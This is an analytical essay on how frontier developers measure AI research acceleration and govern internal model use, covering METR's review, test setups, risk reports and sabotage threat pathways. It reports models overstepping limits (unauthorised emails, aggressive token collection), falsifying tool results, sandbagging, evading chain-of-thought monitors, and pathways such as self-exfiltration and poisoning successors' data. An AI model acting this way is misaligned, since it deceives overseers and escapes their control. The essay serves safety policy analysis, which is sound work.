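Between August and October 2026, METR tried to measure the acceleration itself. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

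METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main public measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. If the normal gain were ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the low estimate would mean an 11-fold yearly gain and the high estimate about 585-fold.

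Benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers, and many are getting too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A benchmark that models have nearly solved can hide an acceleration, because scores can't rise much further.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including unreleased internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders therefore need to see the models that a rule on internal use is meant to cover in order to judge whether the rule applies.

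Anthropic's policy also requires automation to be a plausible cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples labour, progress in that model is 2.1 times as fast, but if the company also quadruples its compute for experiments, progress is four times as fast. Overlooking the additional compute would therefore overstate AI's contribution. After correcting for this, Tadepalli estimates AI's share at below 50%.

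Even this lower share might satisfy the policy, since just under half of a doubling could still be "substantially attributable" to automation. And if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is arguably an indirect cause of the part due to compute too. The policy lists compute among the other factors but doesn't cover this case. It would be odd if a company could avoid precautions by spending more on experiments.

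### Late evidence and the decision in November

Like Google's acceleration level, benchmark trends can show an acceleration only after it has begun. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research on 1 January and the company needs six months of new models to confirm it. By July, the company will have made what used to be a year's progress while still using the safeguards it had in January.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in AI research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9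 November, Anthropic had still judged that model to be below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

The words "observe or expect" in the policy made this possible. They may be its most useful feature for internal use, since Google's acceleration level does not allow for forecasts. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

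The main advantage of staff surveys is that they are quicker than benchmarks. Cotra reports that Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up from internal models at about 12 times. Under the table's assumptions, that would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because developers in METR's 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

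Anthropic has also handled survey results badly. METR (2026) reviewed the case made in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey was poorly framed and had too few respondents and answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, and asked for more leading indicators.

The August report raises a more serious worry about who reads the evidence. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private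 report. In the ninefold example, this would produce a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not crossed. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it would have led readers to think the threshold was further away than Anthropic believed.

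Anthropic has incentives to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold. Crossing it brings new safeguards and more outside scrutiny of its risk reports, and Anthropic has promised to delay development if it crosses with a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic also chooses the baseline rate of progress that has to double, and attributing a fast year to causes other than AI can raise that baseline. But a company about to sell shares may also have reasons to declare the threshold met, since it may want to show investors rapid progress and may face legal trouble if it leaves a known risk out of its prospectus. Anthropic declared the threshold met before any single model had clearly reached it, which is evidence against the suspicion that it would always find a reason to wait.

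Giving METR access also counts against it, although the public got little of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is real, since a detailed account of what accelerates research could make the race faster. But an evaluator with regular access to the unredacted data could publish whether the threshold has been crossed without revealing any methods. Because the estimates are so uncertain, Anthropic should also apply the safeguards once it can't rule out a doubling, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities, rather than wait for the central estimate to pass a factor of two.

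### Perplexity as a rival yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only with adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity depends on neither surveys nor benchmarks.

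Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that came next. Over *N* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options.

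Perplexity has an advantage for internal use because staff can compute it on every checkpoint during training, before anyone has used the model for real work, and without judging how much faster the research is going. It measures the level of a model's ability, not research acceleration, but a company could track how quickly the score falls from one model to the next.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection is the most damaging for a research trigger, because a model learns to work through a long project largely in the training that follows text prediction. That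 training can make it a much better researcher without making it better at predicting text. A developer could also easily game the measure by stopping improvements in text prediction just short of the limit and putting the remaining compute into reinforcement learning.

That shift could make internal use more dangerous, because the sharp rise in evaluation awareness that Hobbhahn reported in 2025 occurred in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. A limit on training compute would not be an easy substitute. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. An unexpectedly large drop in perplexity during training could still serve as an early warning, and would be a good reason to run research tests such as TasteVal before staff get the model.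 But the absence of such a drop would not be evidence that the model is safe to use.

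## Testing models under the conditions in which developers use them

A developer that tests a model before staff get it has to predict what staff will be able to do with it. That depends on the model's weights, the software that runs it, the tools and files it can reach, and the computation used for each task. If staff have better software or tools, access to more files, or more computation than the testers had, the model can fall below a threshold in testing but exceed it in daily use without further training.

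### Why staff can get more from a model than testers do

An evaluator might give one copy of a model a self-contained programming problem, a few standard tools and an hour. A researcher at the company that developed the model can give it the whole code base and the records of past experiments, including unpublished failures, and let it work overnight. The researcher may also have a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. The lack of refusals matters a lot for hacking tasks but less for AI research, because models have little reason to refuse to debug a training run.

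*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that using more computation when a model runs can raise its effective abilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. One simple method, best-of-N, is to run the same task N times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a research task in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent. In 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A tester who allowed only one attempt would place this model far below a threshold of 50%. Staff benefit from the extra attempts only if they can tell which one succeeded, which is easy when the task is to make code run faster and much harder when it is to find a promising research idea.

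Agents working together can also do things that one agent would not. A test with a single agent could not have shown how OpenAI's agents would use a shared message board during the break-in at Hugging Face.

Testers sometimes omit much simpler methods. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling and asking the model for a chain of thought before it answers. Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in an internal report, thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model, and began to track such gaps systematically. It was probably right about the risk from its 2024 models, but the same omissions could change the conclusion about a model close to a threshold.

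The review also found that Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that nobody would have to rush. Fewer but better tests are reasonable when a company releases a model twice a year, but they suit internal use less well because engineers can improve the tools around a model at any time.

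### One model, two verdicts on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, shows unusually clearly how much the setup matters. The model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. A score of 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

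Other models show similar differences. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and cover only the benchmark's public games.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
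| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

If a framework required extra monitoring for any model that scored 85% or more, a company that used the standard setup would find GPT-6.2 Astra almost 15 points below the threshold and add no monitoring. With the adapted setup, it would find the same weights 15 points above the threshold and have to start monitoring. The standard setup could also lead a framework to cover the wrong model. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 81.2%, so a threshold of 75% would cover Fable and exempt Astra, even though Astra can get a perfect score with the adapted setup.

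ARC Prize says the standard setup shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapted setup shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A rule on internal use needs the second measurement. OpenAI uses both memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and its researchers have used Codex to monitor and debug training runs, so the adapted setup is closer to what the company's own staff have.

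A tester could not have closed the gap by spending more on the standard setup. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. But in the adapted setup, the model scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", and that run cost about $23,500, compared with $26,100 for the best standard run. A company that used the standard setup with the largest budget might well have believed it had tested the model thoroughly.

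OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that this score depends on the software around the model. This is fair criticism of a claim about the model alone, but safeguards must cover the model and its software together. A developer that advertises the higher score it gets with this software should use the same setup when it checks its safety thresholds.

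These gaps may not be the same size in AI research, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and memory may matter more in them than in some research tasks. But memory probably also matters in long research projects, since an agent that forgets why an experiment failed is likely to repeat it.

### Google DeepMind's note on research thresholds

Tests for misuse need to allow for people who put more effort into a model than the testers do. A criminal group with stolen weights could spend a year on further training and better tools, while a test may take only a few weeks. Google DeepMind accepts this need in its *Frontier Safety Framework* and seeks to test models with suitable agent software and enough computation to assess the systems that people are likely to build with them.

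A short note in the framework treats machine-learning research differently. As a frontier AI company, Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, Google's researchers should be among the first to benefit. The company may therefore use its own research progress, in addition to tests, to judge whether a model is near or at a research threshold.

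Testing models under the conditions in which developers use them is a good way to address much of the elicitation problem. Google doesn't have to guess which tools its researchers will have, because the researchers' results already reflect the tools, private data and computation they use.

The note's assumption about effort is weaker than it looks, because a small group can find a better method without spending more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% under OpenAI's own improved settings. Zeng and colleagues didn't change the model's weights, though it helped somewhat that they reran the games with weak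 results at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score.

This shows that a developer can get far less out of its own model than the model is capable of, though it doesn't refute Google's assumption about research, since OpenAI had presumably put little effort into puzzle games. If Google's research has not sped up, the model may be unable to speed it up, or staff may not yet have found the right way to use it. Observed acceleration is therefore strong evidence that a model has reached the threshold, but a lack of acceleration is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

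The effort outsiders could put into a model matters more for theft than for sabotage. A misaligned agent inside Google works with Google's tools, so the company's own experience is the right guide to the risk of sabotage. But Google's research thresholds also determine how well it secures the weights, and a state with strong laboratories or a rival with better agent software might steal them. Either could achieve more with the model than Google has, so Google still needs to base security decisions on the conservative tests it uses for misuse.

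The argument also depends on how well Google observes internal use. It would need to know which teams use a model, for what work and with how much computation, and whether their results improved for some other reason. The difficulties of measuring research acceleration at Anthropic all apply here. Even a good measure of the overall pace of research would miss a model that helped with most research but quietly did poor work on safety. If a model held back in all its research, Google would see no acceleration and could underestimate its capabilities.

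Finally, like the acceleration threshold, this evidence comes too late for the first period of use. Google could make an earlier estimate by treating the previous model's effect as a minimum. If the previous model sped up a team's work by half and the new one does better on the same team's tasks, Google should assume the new one will speed up the work by at least as much, unless Google finds evidence to the contrary.

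### What developers disclose about internal versions

Outsiders can rarely check whether a test matched the conditions inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on models they use internally. The outside access it describes mostly concerned safeguards. British and US government testers, for example, received non-public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers and found ways past them. This kind of access helps show whether the classifiers work, but not how much more the model can do with the tools staff have.

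OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is more informative than most about internal use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been using both models internally, under controls similar to those for customers. OpenAI found that Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and called it the first such model it was deploying externally. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. OpenAI also increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment, going beyond the security controls its framework specifically requires for this threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that these steps would be enough when it mattered most.

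### Models that recognise tests or underperform in them

Evaluation awareness, which weakened Apollo Research's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, also makes tests of ability less reliable. A model might deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions or more training. Better tools and a larger budget would not help testers much if the model was sandbagging.

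OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, so its written reasoning is less useful for detecting whether it was deliberately underperforming. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores for the two models imply that alignment has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible, although the scores alone can't show how much of the newer model's good behaviour depended on it recognising that it was being tested.

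Results on OpenAI's tests for the High biological threshold got slightly worse from one model to the next, and Mowshowitz mentions sandbagging as a possible reason. He raises it as a general worry, and the small decline could also be noise or a side effect of training for other skills. Still, testers have reason to investigate when a more capable model does worse than its predecessor. They could briefly train a copy on correct solutions and check whether its score rises more than that little training should explain.

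Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is, so developers can't assume that daily use will always reveal more ability than a test. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Astra 6.2 is very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, but often misjudges what a user wants. The model also leads on TasteVal, the test of choosing experiments, though Mowshowitz warns that leaked test material may have contributed. A model like this could cross a research threshold in tests but help researchers less than its score suggests.

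### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to test the setup that staff will use, with the same model version, agent software, tools and computing budget, and a realistic number of agents working together. This should also reduce evaluation awareness, because a test that resembles ordinary work gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. However, real permissions make the test itself dangerous, as OpenAI learned in July. A sealed copy of the internal systems with fake credentials would be safer, though a capable model might notice the difference. Developers would still need a standard setup to compare models over time. ARC Prize has decided to publish scores from both setups, clearly labelled.

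Developers can also act before a model's test results reach the threshold, to allow for ability that the tests missed, but it is hard to know how large this margin should be. Anthropic's early policy called for a margin that would cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. It had no technique for predicting such margins confidently and relied on observation and rough forecasts. Even a margin based on measurement can be too small. If OpenAI had added the 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained from better settings to GPT-6 Astra's standard score, it would have predicted 87.7%, about 12 points too low. The two models played different sets of games, but developers always have to apply a margin from known conditions to new ones.

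Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve as this kind of margin, and the company may adjust them or test more often if progress speeds up. But its rule for retesting after further training has a gap. Google considers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and benchmark scores. If engineers add better memory software to the same weights, the first three stay the same, and the scores change only if someone reruns the benchmarks with that software.

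A rule for internal use should therefore also require a new test after important changes to the agent software, the computing budget or the number of agents working together. Companies change their tools too often to do a full assessment each time, but they could automatically run a short, fixed set of research tasks after each change and do the full assessment if the score rises sharply. Each of ARC Prize's runs with GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, so cost is a modest obstacle for tests of this size. Realistic research tests are harder to run reliably and need more infrastructure, which is another reason to keep the frequent version short.

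Developers can learn from real use which tests they are missing. For example, OpenAI based a test of Astra on the Hugging Face break-in. Such tests are realistic because they are based on real incidents, but a later model may recognise the test if it has learned about the incident.

Some information about real use would also help outsiders judge whether the tests were adequate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report how internal models differ from public ones, what share of internal computation the internal models use, and whether agents typically run without human direction for minutes or for days. It also asks for results on evaluation awareness and for evidence that testers tried to make the model fool its monitors. If a company tested a model on one-hour tasks and then let it work unsupervised for three days, a regulator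 could see the mismatch without learning anything about the research.

A model's test results will sometimes differ from its performance in real use. If staff get more from a model than testers did, the company should apply the stricter safeguards at once and find out why the tests missed the extra capability. If a model looks weaker in daily work than in tests, the company should usually keep the safeguards, because staff may not have learned to use it well yet. It could relax them after showing that the test score was inflated, for example by leaked answers.

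## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and the demand for a safety argument

If a model does badly enough in tests, its developer needs only a short argument that using it is safe. A model that can't carry out a ten-step plan can't secretly sabotage a research programme, whatever its aims. This argument gets weaker as scores rise, and it fails once tests can no longer show that the model is incapable of sabotage. The developer then has to explain why a particular use of a capable model is safe.

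Such an explanation is an affirmative safety argument. Its most formal version is a safety case, which Google DeepMind already requires at its research thresholds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of deployment in a given context. The context matters a lot for internal use, because a model may be safe for summarising meetings but not for editing the code that trains its successor.

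### How the duty began

In 2025, Anthropic required a safety argument once a model reached its entry-level researcher threshold. The company then had to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

Anthropic wrote a pilot report before any model had triggered the duty. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The full text, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), still relied heavily on the models' limitations. The first two of its three key claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks and weak at deception in them. Anthropic added that it was not highly confident that its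 tests had brought out the model's full ability to deceive and sabotage.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, though the possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. At the launch of Opus 4.5, the company had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so it had to write the safety argument regardless of this finding. Such a promise also reduces the temptation to find that a model falls just short of a threshold.

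Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after releasing the model. Staff had been using the model before the release, so the company was defending a use already under way.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concerns the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could do this because of a persistent hidden aim, an aim that appears only in some situations, or an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic left out threats in which people play the central role, so the argument doesn't cover employees who use a model to seize power.

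Anthropic examined eight threat pathways, six of which could begin inside the company. In those six, the model could do slightly poor work across all safety research, sabotage one particular safety project, leave weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison those models' training data. It could also copy itself outside the company and operate independently, or keep an unauthorised copy running on Anthropic's own machines. In the other two, it could sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

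To poison its successor's training data, for instance, Opus 4.6 would need a reason to do it, the skill to hide the change, and a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic argued that all three were unlikely to occur together.

Anthropic's first evidence about Opus 4.6's aims came from experience with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of a persistent hidden aim, and Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic said it can't use this argument for every future model, because the argument depends on a predecessor that is not dramatically less capable.

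Anthropic also looked directly for misaligned behaviour in simulated scenarios and real use, and found that Opus 4.6 sometimes went too far to complete its tasks. The model sent emails without permission, collected login tokens aggressively and occasionally falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic thought the simple goal of completing assigned tasks explained this pattern well, and it saw no attempt by the model to hide this behaviour from a monitor that could read its reasoning.

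Anthropic had tested whether its audits would detect a hidden aim by running them on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated audit caught seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming in research, which resembles the first of the eight pathways and is easy to mistake for ordinary weakness. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and did not flag two harmless ones. However, Anthropic had not explicitly trained those three models to conceal what they were doing.

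The evidence on ability was less convincing. In the SHADE-Arena test, testers told the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded in 18% of attempts when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read the reasoning. Anthropic concluded that it would almost certainly catch a model with a real hidden goal and only this much skill. That is reasonable for a plan with several steps, because a saboteur that had to succeed three times would do so in about 0.6% of cases (0.18³) if the attempts were independent. But a saboteur that had to succeed only once would have an 18% chance, so the score is much less reassuring about a single irreversible act.

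Anthropic gave almost no weight to its results from a second test, on rare and deliberate failures, because it had very little confidence in them. It got a clearer result when it replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding information in its choice of words. Anthropic inferred that the model would struggle to plan complicated sabotage without leaving traces in its reasoning.

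The safeguards were meant to address any remaining risk. Anthropic monitored agents' coding sessions after the fact, checked proposed code changes and secured the model weights. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

This was a good argument that Opus 4.6 had no persistent hidden aim, because several kinds of evidence supported that conclusion and the model still made too many mistakes to keep up a long deception. As Anthropic acknowledged, the argument was weaker at ruling out misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations. No audit can test every situation, and someone who tampered with the training data could plant a behaviour that almost never appears.

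### From one model to regular Risk Reports

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the affirmative case with regular Risk Reports on the company's models and safeguards as a whole. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, largely reused the structure of the argument for Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately analyzed one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It examined whether the model could keep secrets, reason without visible steps, and act both carefully and decisively, all skills a saboteur would need.

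Anthropic's second and latest regular report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long. Its misalignment argument focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) describes as unreleased.

| Part of the argument | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, August 2026 |
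|---|---|---|
| Ability to act covertly | Very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous aims from the assessment | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Known misalignment | Overeagerness, unlikely to contribute to any pathway | Low expected harm |
| Hidden aims in most situations | Very low chance | Very unlikely |
| Hidden aims in some situations | Not common, but some risk remains | Low expected harm |
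| Safeguards | Enough to manage the remaining risk | Likely to prevent catastrophe, but only "somewhat likely" if hidden aims are pervasive |
| Overall risk of sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Low |

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the August argument, breaks the risk down by type of misalignment. For each type, Anthropic in effect multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the chance that the safeguards fail. It then adds up the results.

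The claim about covert ability comes first because an error in it would affect two of the three factors that determine the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model has pervasive hidden aims, a 10% chance that these would lead to catastrophe if unchecked, and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk is then 0.03%. If the model turns out to be good at evading oversight, a clean audit is weaker evidence against hidden aims, so the chance that it has them might rise to 5%. The same skill would help the model get past the monitors, so the chance that the safeguards fail might rise to 90%. The risk would then be 0.45%, or 15 times as high.

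Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. It also considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from its own use, at least for misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in some situations. This contrasts with the original focus of its framework, which, like the others, concentrated on misuse by outsiders.

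*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that the risk rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because models had nearly saturated its best tests.

### What version 3.4 requires for internal models

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report must cover every public model. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition.

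The provision on autonomous research is useful because Anthropic can apply it based on how staff use a model, without determining how capable the model is. But the policy does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", so a team that skims a daily summary of its agents' work could argue that the research is not fully autonomous.

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the company used all the time it allows itself, a model that staff started using just after one of these dates could be in use for about seven months before its first analysis.

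Under a separate rule with a shorter deadline, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days begin with that determination, not with the first use, so a company that is slow to reach a conclusion gets more time. Staff had Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic published its analysis 42 days later, on 7 April. Under the current wording, it would have met the deadline if it had made its determination on 8 March or later.

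In its regular reports, Anthropic must also look back at the internal models it put into use between reports and discuss whether the decision to use each one still seems reasonable. This forces the company to compare its judgement with what happened, although it can't prevent a bad decision.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must omit so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. An outside reviewer then gets a version with almost nothing removed and has 30 days to comment publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, can request a review in other cases.

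The August report shows how this rule can miss the cases that most need review. Anthropic had withheld an estimate of research acceleration, and because the estimate was just below the threshold, the policy did not require a review. Anthropic let METR examine the private version anyway, and METR was free to disclose whether the company had redacted its review and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

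The November decision that Anthropic had met the threshold was about the company's overall progress, but the definition of "highly capable" refers to a model. On a literal reading, Anthropic could be past the threshold without having a model that makes outside review compulsory. For the next report, due by mid-February 2027, Anthropic should treat the November decision as enough to require outside review.

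### A duty to report and not a condition of use

These rules require Anthropic to report on its internal models, but staff can start using a model before the company publishes anything about it. No level of risk in a report automatically requires Anthropic to stop using the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant decisions on development and deployment, but the policy doesn't specify what would justify a refusal.

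In earlier, stricter versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separates what the company expects to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations now include making a strong argument that models will not commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

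Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, and another if it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can argue convincingly that their models are safe. Neither applies in a close race where some developers are careless, which is the most likely situation and perhaps the most dangerous.

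Critics, including reviewers for the Future of Life Institute in July, respond that such promises undermine safety frameworks in general. If every developer makes its limits depend on the others, nobody has to stop first. A promise that lapses under competitive pressure also gives the public little protection, because developers are most tempted to take risks when they face that pressure.

Anthropic's reason is serious when the alternative is to pause training for months, but much weaker for most safeguards on internal use. OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to the computation needed to run the monitored models, and Anthropic's first review before internal use took a day. Delays and added computation of this size would hardly give the lead to a careless competitor. The safeguards also protect the developer, because a model that sabotages research harms its own company first. Anthropic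 could therefore promise unconditionally that no model will do large-scale autonomous research until someone has approved a written argument for that use, and keep its conditional wording for long pauses.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In guidelines from 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice.

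According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation would cover three kinds of safeguard. First, OpenAI wants staff to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and to track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Second, it wants several layers of security around the sandboxes and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. Third, it wants monitors to catch known kinds of misalignment and the run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

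Before senior managers review the documentation, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The reviewers include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a flaw in the sandbox, later invalidates the argument.

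The individual veto is an advantage over letting the most senior person decide. The dissenting report is also valuable, because people who have spent weeks building an argument are badly placed to see its flaws. But all these people work for OpenAI, and the managers who hold the veto also want the model finished.

A safety argument is also harder to write for a model in training than for a finished one, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model while staff assess it. Evidence from the first week may be out of date by the fourth, which is a good reason to require an argument before a run continues as well as before it starts. An argument about a sealed training environment won't show that the finished model is safe with access to the company's code, so OpenAI needs a separate argument for internal use.

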